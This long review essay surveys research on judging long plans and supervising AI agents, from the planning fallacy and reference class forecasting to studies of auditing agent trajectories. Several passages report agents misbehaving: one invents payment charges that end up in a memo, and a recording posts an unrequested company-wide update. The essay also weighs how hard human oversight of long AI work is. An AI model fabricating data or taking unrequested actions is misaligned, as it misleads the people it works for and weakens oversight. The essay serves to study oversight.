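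Howell thinks this shows that founders learn from honest feedback, and some of them surely saved themselves years of work. But a low score can also help cause the failure it predicts. If the manager tells a team that its billing plan is the weakest of three, and the team gives up because of that, the manager's prediction will come true. The competitions that kept rankings secret are a fairer test, and the rankings predicted success there too.

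### Judging one's own plan

People who judge their own plans know the details and still tend to underestimate how long the work will take. They expect their project to go smoothly even when they know that similar ones ran late, which Kahneman and his colleague Amos Tversky called the planning fallacy. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994), Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked 37 students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average and took 55. Even when they assumed that everything would go as badly as it could, they predicted only 49.

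When other students thought aloud while predicting, they mostly described how the work would go and rarely mentioned past deadlines. They attributed their earlier delays to unusual events such as a broken computer. Observers who predicted other people's finishing times made more use of the past and erred in the opposite direction, overestimating how long the work would take.

This is good news for overseers, who are observers by definition. The manager has no pride invested in the agent's twelve-week schedule and may find it easier to doubt. But a detailed plan makes it easy to imagine each step going as described, which is the mistake the students made. The manager keeps the observer's advantage only by thinking about other projects while reading the plan.

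Budgets for large public projects are also often too optimistic, and the sums are far larger. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl, 2002) compared the budgets of 258 transport projects with their final costs. Almost nine in ten went over budget, with average overruns of 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. Honest mistakes should become rarer as people learn from them, so the researchers concluded that many promoters had deliberately understated costs to win approval.

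In *What Causes Cost Overrun in Transport Infrastructure Projects?* (2004), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl also related the errors to the projects' length, which few researchers have done. Each extra year between the decision to build and the opening was associated with about 4.6 more percentage points of cost overrun. This is partly because projects in trouble take longer to finish. The figure is also based on how long projects actually took, while an overseer knows only how long a project is supposed to take.

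Computer projects are more relevant to the manager, and their cost overruns are worse. In *How Big Things Get Done*, Flyvbjerg and Dan Gardner (2023) put the average cost overrun at 73% for information technology and only 1% for solar power. The average for computer projects is so high because about 18% of the projects overran by 50% or more, and those overran by 447% on average. A manager who had seen a dozen computer projects would have about a one in eleven chance of never having seen an overrun of 50% or more.

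### Borrowing other people's outcomes

In the 1970s, Kahneman joined a team writing a school textbook in Israel. The members privately estimated how long they still needed. The answers centred on about two years, and the team's expert on curricula gave a similar figure. Kahneman then asked the expert how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The team carried on and took eight years.

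Reference class forecasting makes a routine of Kahneman's question. The forecaster ignores the plan's details at first and starts from the record of similar projects. For the billing plan, it would work like this:

1. The manager finds a group of comparable projects that have ended, including the failures. Suppose a consultant supplies records of 20 companies that replaced their billing systems.
2. The manager divides the time each project took by the time its plan allowed, and sorts the results. Suppose ten of the 20 took no more than 1.3 times as long as planned, and 16 took no more than 1.8 times.
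3. The manager decides how much risk of delay the company can accept and applies the matching figure. Twelve weeks becomes about 16 for an even chance of finishing on time, or 22 for an 80% chance.
4. The manager changes these figures only if there is good evidence that this project differs from the other 20.

The method suits an inexperienced overseer because it requires only the records of people who have run long projects. It also resembles Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimizer's curse, which is to pull each estimate towards the average.

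The British government adopted the method for transport projects in 2004. It told planners to add 40% to a rail budget if they would accept an even chance of an overrun, and 57% if they would accept only a one-in-five chance. An early application to a planned tram line in Edinburgh raised the promoter's estimate from £320 million to about £400 million. Edinburgh never built that line as planned. Even with this warning of an overrun, the shortened network it opened in 2014 was years late and cost £776 million against a budget of £545 million.

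Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) tested the method more directly in *Practical Application and Empirical Evaluation of Reference Class Forecasting for Project Management*. Using 56 completed projects, mostly in construction, they compared it with two standard techniques, one that simulates the schedule thousands of times and one that extrapolates from progress so far. Reference class forecasting was the most accurate for both cost and time, especially when the reference projects closely resembled the new one. Buehler and colleagues found something similar with students, whose optimism disappeared when they had to connect past experience to their prediction.

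Critics object to how Flyvbjerg measures overruns. His baseline is the budget at the time of the decision to build, and many projects grow after that because somebody adds a station or a lane. Peter Love and colleagues (2013), in *Determining the Probability of Project Cost Overruns*, measured from the signing of the contract instead and found an average overrun of 12% in 276 Australian projects. Each baseline has its uses, but a person approving a plan needs the earlier one, because the additions will cost money too.

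Choosing the reference class is harder. The billing plan could count as a software project, a billing project or a project run by an AI agent. Each class could give a different forecast, and the last may contain hardly any finished projects. A promoter who wants approval can pick the class that makes the plan look best. A larger budget can also cause the higher spending it was meant to cover, because contractors who know about the extra 57% may find ways to spend it.

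Like Smith and Winkler's remedy, the method mostly corrects expectations. It won't show which of three rival billing plans is best, so someone still has to read the plans to choose between them.

### Which long plans can be judged on paper

MIT's mentors may have done better in some sectors because those plans changed less after the mentors read them. A company built on a patented medical device cannot easily switch to a different business. The founders of a phone app can test an idea in a week, drop it and start on another, so if they succeed, it may be with a product that no mentor saw. Scott and colleagues favour this explanation. They cite a study of companies that went public, whose core business had stayed fairly stable since the first business plan while the managers changed. However, that study covers only companies that did well, which may have had less reason to change.

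If the explanation is right, the length of a plan matters less than how much of it will stay the same over that time. A medical device usually takes longer to reach customers than an app does, yet the mentors were better at judging devices. The billing plan is for software, but its aim, the tax rules and the customers' contracts are all fixed, so the manager can check on paper whether the plan covers them. The manager can't check what the agent will do if 2% of the invoices disagree in week nine, because that isn't written down, so approving that part amounts to trusting the agent.

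Railway plans change far less during a project than app plans do, but railways still tend to cost much more than planned. A judge working from the documents alone might therefore pick the right line to build and still be badly wrong about its cost.

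## Research plans judged before and after they were carried out

Records of investors and grant reviewers seldom show how rejected plans would have turned out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, avoided this problem by having researchers carry out ideas regardless of reviewers' scores. The same ideas were scored before and after the work, so the study is the closest thing to a direct test of whether people can judge a plan of some length.

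The ideas came from the group's earlier study, *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024). Experts in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, each proposed a new way of prompting language models, for example to make them less biased or better at mathematics. An AI agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, wrote proposals on the same topics. 79 reviewers scored the proposals without knowing which ones the AI had written.

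In the second study, 43 researchers chose topics they knew, and each received a randomly chosen idea on one of those topics. Nineteen got an idea from a human and 24 got one from an AI. They had three months to carry it out, about as long as the billing plan, and spent an average of 103 hours on it, less than three weeks of full-time work. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Each handed in their code and a short paper, and 58 reviewers scored the results on a scale from 1 to 10, again without knowing where the ideas came from.

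| Average score | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The first reviewers expected the AI ideas to work clearly better than the human ones. When carried out, the AI ideas worked slightly worse, although that difference could easily be chance. Effectiveness scores fell by 1.88 points for AI ideas and 0.05 for human ones, and the difference between these drops is much harder to put down to chance. A funder who relied on the early scores would have favoured the AI ideas without getting better results.

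The reviewers could not tell which human ideas would work, although their average scores for those ideas were accurate. The correlation between an idea's predicted and final effectiveness was 0.02 for human ideas and 0.17 for AI ideas. For overall scores, it was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. The AI ideas that excited reviewers most beforehand tended to excite them less than the others afterwards, with a correlation of −0.32. On human ideas the reviewers resembled Ben, who gave every plan the same accurate average, but on AI ideas their average was wrong as well.

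These correlations are very imprecise because there were so few projects. The 95% confidence interval for effectiveness runs from about −0.44 to 0.47 for human ideas and from −0.25 to 0.54 for AI ideas. The reviewers may have had some skill, but the data provide little evidence of it.

One reason for the weak correlations is that the first reviewers disagreed with one another, and each idea had only two to four of them. If their scores for the same human idea had been unrelated, the average scores for the 49 human ideas would have had a standard deviation of about 1.15, and the actual figure was 1.14. Reviewers agreed slightly more about the AI ideas, whose average scores had a standard deviation of 1.23, compared with about 1.1 for unrelated scores. An average of two or three nearly unrelated opinions can't predict much, even if some of the reviewers had good judgment.

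### What the reviewers missed

Many of the first reviewers judged how good the paper would be if the idea worked, rather than whether it would work. One wrote that the outcome was "pretty hard to predict" and that a successful version would be worth publishing anywhere. Their overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and only 0.10 with feasibility. A manager makes the same error by approving the billing plan because the new system would be wonderful, without judging whether the plan is likely to work.

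After the work was done, nearly every reviewer discussed how well the method had performed. They also noticed faults that the first reviewers had almost entirely overlooked, including missing comparisons with rival methods, heavy use of computing power and results that might not hold elsewhere. One AI idea, "Empathetic Cascading Networks", did little better than asking a model to be empathetic. Another needed a lot of computing power.

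Nobody could have known the first of those results from the proposal, but a careful reader could have questioned the computing cost. Some faults were even easier to check. One AI proposal relied on a dataset that doesn't exist, which the researcher discovered only when trying to use it. Another proposed a technique that requires access to a model's internal workings, but the models it was meant for don't provide that access. The first reviewers spent about half an hour on each idea, so some of their errors may have been due more to lack of time than to the limits of foresight.

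AI proposals also included work that was too expensive to do. Six of the 24 included ratings of the output by experts or native speakers, and the researchers used automatic scoring instead in all six. For one idea, about playing roles from different cultures, the use of native speakers had been a major reason for the reviewers' excitement. After the change, a reviewer complained that nobody could tell whether the output had improved. None of the human proposals needed this change. But leaving out the six projects doesn't alter the main result, so overambitious plans explain only a small part of the drop.

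### Other explanations for the drop

The second group of reviewers may have been stricter than the first, which could explain why overall scores fell for human ideas too. But stricter reviewing can't easily explain why effectiveness scores fell only for the AI ideas, since the reviewers didn't know which ideas came from AI.

Regression to the mean is a more serious concern. An unusually high score is partly luck, so a second score will tend to be lower. The AI ideas that researchers received had an average predicted effectiveness of 6.00, compared with about 5.5 for all the AI ideas in the earlier study. The human ideas they received averaged 4.83, compared with 5.10 for the full set. If each group had returned to its own average, the AI ideas would have lost about 0.5 points and the human ideas would have gained about 0.3. That accounts for up to 0.8 of the 1.83 points by which the two changes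 differed, and leaves at least one point unexplained.

The AI ideas had also been through a tougher selection. The agent generated 4,000 rough ideas on each topic, of which only about 200 were distinct, and a ranking step chose the most promising. Each human expert wrote one idea. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of the field, points out that the study therefore compared two whole procedures rather than single ideas. If the ranking favoured whatever also impresses human reviewers, selection would have raised the AI ideas' early scores without making them work better, as the optimizer's curse predicts. That would be a weakness in the reviewers' judgment that any agent able to draft thousands of plans could exploit.

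The people who carried out the ideas could also have affected the results. They spent an average of 113 hours on each human idea and 94 on each AI idea. However, reviewers rated the code as equally good for both kinds of idea and thought the projects had followed the original proposals about equally closely.

It is less clear how far the result applies elsewhere. All the ideas concerned prompting, which is cheap to test, and they came from a model that is now more than two years old, so newer models may propose better ones. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system that carries out ideas automatically and found that the leading models often produced meaningful ideas when they could learn from results. They still described current models as prone to plausible ideas that don't work. Better ideas would raise the final scores, but they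 wouldn't by themselves make reviewers better at telling which ideas are good.

### Picking the better of two ideas

The final scores in that study are still opinions, although the reviewers had seen real results before giving them. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, used measured results. They collected pairs of methods that researchers had tested against each other in a published paper, such as two ways of getting round a language model's safety training. The judges read a description of both methods and predicted which would win on more of the tests.

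Wen and colleagues recruited 25 experts in natural language processing, five for each of five topics. The experts had published 19 papers on average, and about two-thirds had published on the topic they judged. The majority vote of the five picked the better method in 22 of 45 pairs, or 48.9%, about what chance would give. Counting only the best expert on each topic, chosen afterwards, raised the score to just 60%. The researchers also trained a version of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, on the results of 6,000 earlier pairs and gave it a tool for finding related papers. It got 29 of the 45 pairs right, or 64.4%. Leading models of the time without such training did no better than chance on the full set of 1,585 pairs.

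With only 45 pairs, these estimates are imprecise. The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy of the experts' vote is 35% to 63%, so the experts are unlikely to be right two-thirds of the time on pairs like these, but they could well be right 60% of the time. The model's interval is 50% to 77%, which barely includes chance (50%).

The two intervals overlap, and the gap between the experts and the model is only seven pairs. The strength of this evidence depends on how often they disagreed. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would have disagreed on about 23 pairs, with the model right on 15 and the experts on eight. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in five. The gap would be statistically convincing only if they had disagreed on nine pairs or fewer. The experiment is therefore better evidence that experts find the task very hard than that this model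 beat them.

The experts also agreed with each other only slightly more often than chance would predict. On average, an expert voted with the majority of their group 75% of the time. Because each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, five people tossing coins would agree with their majority 69% of the time.

The experts might do better in practice than they did here. They spent only nine minutes on each judgment, and the 45 pairs seem to have been harder than most, since the trained model scored 77% on the full set. Both methods in a pair had also appeared in a published paper, which ruled out plainly hopeless ideas. And the experts often preferred a mathematically complicated method when it was the worse one, a mistake that a warning might correct.

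Wen and colleagues also tried the trained model on 33 comparisons drawn from the ideas that Si and colleagues' researchers had carried out. It picked the winner in 21 (64%, with an interval from 47% to 78%). This result is encouraging because the ideas were unpublished, but 33 comparisons are too few to show that the model would be a useful adviser.

### What AI models can now predict

By 2026, models could beat chance without special training. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) used 11,488 pairs of ideas from public rankings of AI methods. OpenAI's GPT-5 picked the better idea 61% of the time without extra training, while a much smaller model trained on past results did so 77% of the time. Models also did fairly well at comparing finished code. In *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning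 Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), they picked the better of two machine-learning solutions 61.5% of the time when given a report on the data.

The newest models do considerably better, though on a somewhat different task. Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, had AI models propose 288 changes to working machine-learning programs, then ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether a change would help or harm 82% of the time, and its predictions accounted for about half of the variation in the actual results. Under a simple model of the errors, choosing the change it ranked highest would give roughly 70% of the gain from choosing the best one. But the researchers had asked for half of the changes to make the program worse, and a deliberately harmful change may be easier to recognise than the weaker of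 two serious proposals. All five models also underestimated the size of the largest effects.

Predictions of this kind already save computing time. Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, used a language model to choose which of an agent's candidate programs to run. The agent then needed about 15 hours to reach the performance that had previously taken it 24.

Choosing among open-ended ideas is still harder. In *rTaste*, Kanke (2026) asked six leading models to propose small experiments based on recent papers, predict whether each would succeed and rank them. A separate AI agent then attempted all 415 experiments. The models' forecasts were more accurate than a rule that used only the overall success rate, but choosing by their rankings wasn't clearly better than choosing the experiment they had proposed first.

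This evidence doesn't settle how people and current models compare as judges of a three-month project, because Bansal and colleagues tested no human forecasters and Foster and colleagues' whole experiment fitted into a day. A manager could reasonably use a model's prediction to decide which of two quick trials to run first, but has much less reason to rely on it when approving a plan whose results arrive months later.

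### Judges with experience of the right length

Unlike the billing manager, most of the human judges in both experiments had very probably planned and finished projects at least as long as the ones they were judging. Every reviewer of the original proposals had published at least two papers, and half had published 13 or more. Nobody recorded how long those papers took, but research leading to a published paper usually takes months. The judges still did badly, so a lack of experience with plans of that length can't be the only reason people misjudge them.

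Experience may still help. Neither experiment included novices, who might have done worse, and neither asked the experts to judge a five-year programme, which they might have found harder. The results show only that experience with plans of the same length isn't enough to judge them well.

Kahneman and Klein's two conditions suggest why. Researchers learn how their own projects end, but a reviewer rarely finds out what became of a proposal that somebody else rejected. Thirteen papers also provide only 13 outcomes, on different questions. There may be no early sign of whether a new method will work, since researchers run the experiment because nobody knows. A billing changeover is much less original, so somebody who has led several might judge the next one far better than these experts judged research.

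Short experiments can be as hard to predict as three-month projects, even for people who get quick feedback on them. In an A/B test, a company shows two versions of a web page or feature to different users and compares the results, usually within weeks. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) reports how 15 practitioners, each with at least two years' experience running such tests, predicted the outcomes of 50 of them. They were right 48.5% of the time, no better than chance, and their majority vote was right on 24 of the 50. When they felt highly confident, they were right 49% of the time. In an earlier survey, more than 200 practitioners competed for a prize by predicting eight tests. Nobody got the six correct answers needed to win, and the average was 2.3.

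Scientists can sometimes tell which results they can predict. Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026), in *SciPredict*, asked experts to predict the outcomes of recent experiments in physics, chemistry and biology, matching the questions to their specialisms. The experts got about 20% right. Many questions asked for a number or an explanation, so this score can't be compared with the 50% expected from guessing between two options. The experts also rated how feasible it was to predict each outcome without doing the experiment. Their accuracy rose from about 5% on the questions they rated least feasible to about 80% on those they rated most feasible. The AI models scored between 14% and 26%, and their accuracy did not rise in this way with their own feasibility ratings.

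The experts were also more accurate when they felt more confident, unlike the A/B testers. Some of the scientific results followed from established principles, which may be less true of how users respond to a web page. A long plan probably raises some questions that can be answered by reasoning and others that have to be tested, so an overseer could check which kind each part raises. The manager can work out from the billing plan whether every group of customers has a date to move. But nobody can work out in advance how many invoices will disagree in week nine, so that part of the plan needs a trial and a way to undo the change.

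### When results start to arrive

People seem to judge plans better once there are results to look at. In *Sci∏vot*, Sun, Ren and colleagues (2026) built 248 cases from 26 research projects that AI agents had run for weeks or months while senior researchers watched and corrected them. Each case offered the agent's original plan and a version based on the researcher's correction. Judges saw the project's record up to that point and chose which plan to pursue. Researchers new to the project chose the corrected plan 73.4% of the time. The best AI model did so 63.5% of the time, and at medium reasoning effort, four of the five models chose the agent's plan more often than not.

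In one case, a small language model had scored zero on three sets of programming problems, and the agent proposed trying a larger model. The senior researcher kept the small one and told the agent to find suitable tasks. It later turned out that the scoring program had never extracted the model's answers, so any model would have scored zero. In another case, an agent had fixed four of a cloth simulation's six settings at zero in every run and eventually treated its own choice as a fact about cloth. A judge could question either plan without predicting how the whole project would end.

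The 73.4% probably overstates people's ability. The right answer in each case was whatever the senior researcher had preferred, so part of the score may measure how alike researchers think, although Sun and colleagues did check against the projects' later history that the corrections had been useful. They also kept mainly cases on which the models' answers had varied, so the scores don't show how well the models would do on ordinary decisions.

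AI models can use feedback very well themselves. In *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), models and human experts designed a series of machine-learning experiments, seeing each result before choosing the next, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. At least two experts attempted each of the eight tasks. Opus 5.5 matched the best human attempt while using computing time 2.3 times as efficiently, although the confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Nobody had to approve a whole programme of experiments in advance. An early mistake used up some of the 40 hours of computing time, but the person or model could correct it after seeing the next result.

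## People supervising AI agents on long tasks

Researchers have studied people who approve an AI agent's plan, step in while the agent works or audit the result, but the plans have seldom been long. The experiments on approval use plans that take minutes to carry out. In the studies of longer work, people answer questions about tasks that have already ended.

### Approving an agent's plan

In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people work with a language-model agent on six everyday tasks, such as booking a flight or paying by credit card. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan, which people could change, and then carried it out in a simulation, where they could step in to fix mistakes. The researchers looked at how people's involvement in each stage affected the results.

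Involving people helped when the agent had written a flawed plan or made a mistake in carrying it out, but on some tasks people made the plan worse. They also didn't learn to trust the agent when it was right and doubt it when it was wrong. He and colleagues suspect that plausible plans misled them. People also found the work mentally demanding and became less confident in their own decisions. A manager who goes through the billing plan with the agent might therefore fix several faults and still not know whether the plan is sound.

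In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used plans that a reader can check completely. A robot with two grippers has to move balls between rooms, and the plan is a list of its moves. Thirty people each judged eight plans, two from each of four planners, and earned a bonus for accepting correct plans and rejecting wrong ones. One planner was a conventional search program that is always right. The other three used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and half of their plans were wrong.

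People misjudged 24% of the basic language-model plans, although checking them required no forecasting. Random guessing would have given an error rate of 50%. The search program's plans were all correct, but people rejected 12% of them.

Accuracy rose to 88% when the language model's plan came with an explanation, but the explanation included the answer. Before giving a verdict, people read, for example, that the plan was wrong because the robot had left a ball behind. Chen and colleagues conclude that explanations help, but the more surprising result is that people still got 12% of the verdicts wrong.

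People using the fourth planner chose a line in the plan, and the model rewrote the plan from there. They then judged 69% of the plans correctly, and their trust in the planner averaged 4.45 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the basic version. With only thirty people, either difference could be due to chance. If the pattern is real, people who have helped revise a plan may check it less carefully.

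Almost everyone has finished tasks as short as these, so neither experiment shows what happens when a plan runs longer than anything the judge has done. They do suggest that the manager would still have some of the same difficulty with the billing plan if it covered only three days.

### Finding the step that went wrong

In studies of auditing, people review much longer work. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 trajectories, averaging 156 steps, in which agents failed at tasks such as repairing software, planning trips and using websites. Twenty-two graduate students in computer science read them, knowing that the task had failed, and looked for the root-cause step, where the fatal error first appeared. In half the trajectories, that step came at least 48 steps before the end.

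At least two students read each of 294 of the trajectories, giving 310 pairs of answers. The students named the same step in 40.3% of the pairs and steps more than 20 apart in 38.1%. In 66.1% of the pairs, they agreed on which agent in the team was responsible.

The students' answers matched far more often than guessing would produce. Two people choosing steps at random from a 156-step trajectory would match less than 1% of the time and would be more than 20 steps apart about three-quarters of the time. But when the students disagreed, their answers were usually far apart. Of the 185 pairs with different answers, only 31 were within five steps of each other. When two students blamed different agents, the median gap was 42 steps, so they seem to have had different explanations of the failure.

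In one trajectory, an error survived repeated checks. A team of agents had to plan a three-day trip from Plattsburgh to Fort Lauderdale for one person with a budget of $1,200. At step 72, a search returned lodging prices with no indication of whether they were per night. The lodging agent recorded one apartment as costing $317 for two nights, but $317 was the price for one night.

The team chose that apartment. A checking agent approved the budget, then checked the lodging again after a change of transport and kept the same figure. Near the end, the managing agent corrected the amount for food and activities from $357 to $257 but left the lodging at $317, though the two nights cost $634. With flights at $596, travel and lodging alone put the trip $30 over budget.

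Nobody could have found this error from the final itinerary, which lists the apartment without a price. The program that graded the itinerary had failed it for other reasons and never ran its budget test. To find the error, an auditor had to connect a note made almost 150 steps earlier with the rule that prices in this task are per night. The misread rounding rule in the billing plan could go unnoticed in the same way if every later check relied on the agent's own notes about the rule.

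The example also shows that some disagreements are trivial. The lodging agent made the same mistake about five properties, in steps 73 to 77. The official answer is step 73, where the mistake first appears, but the apartment the team chose is in step 74. An auditor who answered 74 would have understood the failure but still been counted as disagreeing.

Another difficulty is that most failed trajectories contain many mistakes. In a preliminary study for *TrajDebug*, Qi, Yin and colleagues (2026) had three people mark every error in 50 failed trajectories. They found 381 errors that all three had marked, or more than seven per trajectory, and the longer trajectories contained more. Excluding the 50 errors that caused the failures, the agents later repaired 62% of the errors, and another 7% had no further effect.

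An auditor therefore has to work out which errors mattered, and people seem to find that harder than spotting them. Qi and colleagues' annotators agreed on which steps were errors with a kappa of 0.54, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their kappa was only 0.38 on what became of those errors. An auditor who stops at the first mistake in the billing agent's record will often have stopped at one that the agent fixed a week later.

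### Whether it failed and why it failed

People agree much more about whether a task succeeded. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduced OS-RecoveryEval, a test of how well agents recover from their own mistakes. Its tasks involve ordinary office and web applications and take about 60 steps. Graduate students used a list of criteria to judge whether an agent had completed each task. For three of the six agents, a second student independently judged 30% of the trajectories. The two students agreed in 97.7%, 89.2% and 98.6% of cases.

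Chance could explain some of this agreement. One of the three agents completed only about 5% of its tasks, so two students who each called a random 5% of its trajectories successful would have agreed about 90% of the time. But the students' kappa scores, which correct for chance agreement, were between 0.77 and 0.88.

A person can judge whether a task succeeded by comparing the result with the request. In one task, an agent had to review someone's subscriptions. At step 14 it skipped seven real payment records and invented the charges, and 50 steps later the invented figures were in a saved memo and a draft post. Anyone who compares the memo with the bank records can see that the task failed, even without knowing about step 14.

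Finding the faulty step is still worthwhile because it makes the error easier to repair. Hu and colleagues replayed 619 failed attempts up to the fatal mistake and let the agents continue. Without being told of an error, the agents completed 48 of the tasks. They completed 63 when told that there had been an error, and 86 when also told the step, the application and the kind of error. Similarly, a manager who could point to the rounding rule would help the billing agent more than one who could only report that some invoices were wrong.

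The timing of the warning probably matters too. When the researchers let another 25 steps pass before the agent took over, it rescued none of 180 tasks, although they could test only the longer failures this way. By then the agents could no longer see the mistake, because they saw only the 20 most recent screenshots. Errors of perception and planning typically stayed hidden for 17 steps, and 60% became visible only at the final step. A manager who inspects the billing project every three weeks could therefore miss an error that isn't visible yet.

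Qi and colleagues found that pairs of annotators agreed on the fatal step 91.2% of the time for customer-service tasks averaging 29 steps, and 66.7% of the time for coding tasks averaging 120 steps.

The coding figure leaves out the hardest cases, because the researchers kept only the 86 of 110 coding trajectories on which at least two of three readers agreed. Including the other 24 lowers agreement to about 52%. The figures imply that all three readers agreed on about 43 trajectories and only two agreed on another 43. The readers had also seen the details of the failed tests and the answers of three AI models, which may have drawn them towards the same step.

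| Study | Type of work | Average steps | Question | Pairs of people who agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | Customer service | 29 | Which step caused the failure? | 91% |
| Hu and colleagues | Office and web tasks | 60 | Did the agent complete the task? | 89–99% |
| Qi and colleagues | Coding | 120 | Which step caused the failure? | 67% (about 52% with the dropped cases) |
| Zhang and colleagues | Mixed | 156 | Which step caused the failure? | 40% |

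### Agreement, accuracy and length

Auditors can agree without being accurate. Two who always blame the last step before a failure, for example, will agree every time and usually be wrong. Disagreement is more informative, because it means at least one of them is wrong.

If each trajectory in LongRCA Bench has one correct root-cause step, at least one of the two students was wrong in the 59.7% of pairs that disagreed. The students' average accuracy could then be at most about 70%, and only if one of the two was right in each disagreement and both were right whenever they agreed. If they made their errors independently, the limit falls to about 63%, because two people who are each right 63% of the time will both be right about 40% of the time, which is the share of pairs that agreed. The agreement rate sets no lower limit on accuracy, since students who agreed may have made the same mistake.

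A failure may not always have a single step to blame. If it took two mistakes, reasonable people could disagree about which one to choose. Zhang and colleagues wrote rules for some of these cases and had two experts settle disputes. They also dropped 60 of the 1,200 trajectories they reviewed, some because they were still ambiguous. Clear procedures may help too. In a practice round on 100 trajectories, pairs of students named the same step only 24.7% of the time. The definition stayed the same afterwards, but the students learned better ways to search the records and document their evidence. The later trajectories may also have been easier.

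The studies in the table differ in too many ways besides length to show that people find the fatal step less often as trajectories get longer, though this may be true. Following a conversation about an airline ticket requires different knowledge from debugging software, and a step can be one short message or a long page of test results. The students in LongRCA Bench also used neutral summaries to navigate the trajectories, while Qi and colleagues' annotators saw suggested answers.

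The results for AI systems don't fall steadily with length either. The best automatic method in LongRCA Bench found the official step in 35% of the trajectories with up to 63 steps, 19% of those with 173 to 220 steps, and 24% of the longest ones. Here too, the short and long trajectories came from different mixtures of tasks.

Researchers could isolate the effect of length by planting the same rounding error in week two of a three-week project and of a twelve-week version, then giving each version to different auditors. They would also need to record the longest project each auditor had completed. None of these studies reports this, so they can't show whether more experienced planners would agree or be right more often.

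People seemed to have an advantage over the automatic method. On trajectories read by several students, the method matched a randomly chosen student's answer about 24% of the time, while the students matched one another 40% of the time. The method ran on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, but it did somewhat better with stronger models on a smaller sample.

### Work that looks finished

People may agree about success partly because many failures are obvious. In *AgentHorizon*, Lù, Vattikonda and colleagues (2026) set out to make failures hard to spot. Professional annotators wrote pairs of instructions that differed in an important requirement, then recorded themselves carrying out both on a computer. Each recording should count as a success when matched with its own instruction, but when the researchers swapped the two, each became a failure that looked like competent, finished work. In one 115-step recording,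 an annotator making a logo draws a pentagon where the instruction asks for a triangle, then colours and exports the logo without a problem.

The researchers tested AI judges on these tasks, which have a median of 121 steps. They scored each judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes it accepts and the share of failures it rejects. A judge that accepts everything scores 50%. On the harder part of the benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, using tools to search the record, scored highest at 80.9%. It rejected 90.0% of the failures but accepted only 71.8% of the successes.

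That score is partly due to how the researchers chose the harder tasks, by picking those that three other AI models often got wrong. GPT-5.5 scored 92.6% on the rest. The model dates from April 2026, so newer ones may do better. The researchers didn't give people the same test, so we can't tell from the score whether a human overseer would do better or worse.

The way the benchmark was built is more informative about human judgment. Reviewers checked all 850 recordings that were supposed to be successes. They were satisfied with 388, and the other 462 went to arbitration. The arbitrators kept 135 and dropped 327, or 38% of all the recordings, because nobody could resolve the reviewers' concerns. This happened even though the recordings showed professionals carrying out tasks they had designed themselves, in about twelve minutes each.

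Some of the dropped recordings probably contained real mistakes, but in others the screenshots may not have provided enough evidence. The researchers didn't collect independent verdicts, so nobody knows how often two reviewers would have raised the same concern.

By contrast, the reviewers kept all 850 of the swapped tasks as failures. This was expected, because the researchers had designed the tasks to fail, but it also fits the earlier point that rejecting bad work is easier than approving good work.

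The appearance of the work was almost no help to an AI judge. When the researchers withheld the instruction, one model accepted nearly all of the recordings, successes and failures alike. It did no better than chance when it had the instruction but only the final screenshot. The manager could be in a similar position after reading the billing agent's last status report, because a tidy final screen may not show which customers the agent moved or whom it emailed.

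Unrequested actions were particularly hard for the AI judges to identify. In one recording, somebody completes the task but also posts an update to a company-wide channel, which the instruction didn't ask for. GPT-5.5 correctly labelled 24% of such side effects, compared with 78% of cases where the work missed its main goal. The manager of the billing project should therefore check whether the agent did what the plan required and what else it did.

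### Reading takes longer than doing

Careful review can take many times longer than the work itself. Lù and colleagues' contractor reported an average of 3.15 hours of review per recording, about 16 times the recording's length. The reviewers had to produce reliable labels for a benchmark, so an ordinary manager could spend less time. The whole job, including making the recordings, took 6,077.5 hours. The original estimate was 1,960 hours, but the annotators needed extra rounds of review while they agreed on standards.

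The students in LongRCA Bench typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on a trajectory. The average trajectory contains about 182,000 characters, or roughly 30,000 words, which would take two hours to read at an ordinary pace. Much of that text is routine output from tools, but the students must still have skimmed or relied on the summaries. With more time, they might have agreed with each other more often.

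On longer tasks, it soon becomes impossible for overseers to read everything. In *Transect*, Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) describe an agent that wrote a machine-learning paper with the help of 79 sub-agents, which it started and instructed. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens (word fragments), or nearly ten million words. Reading them would take one person about 16 weeks of full-time work, which is longer than the entire billing plan.

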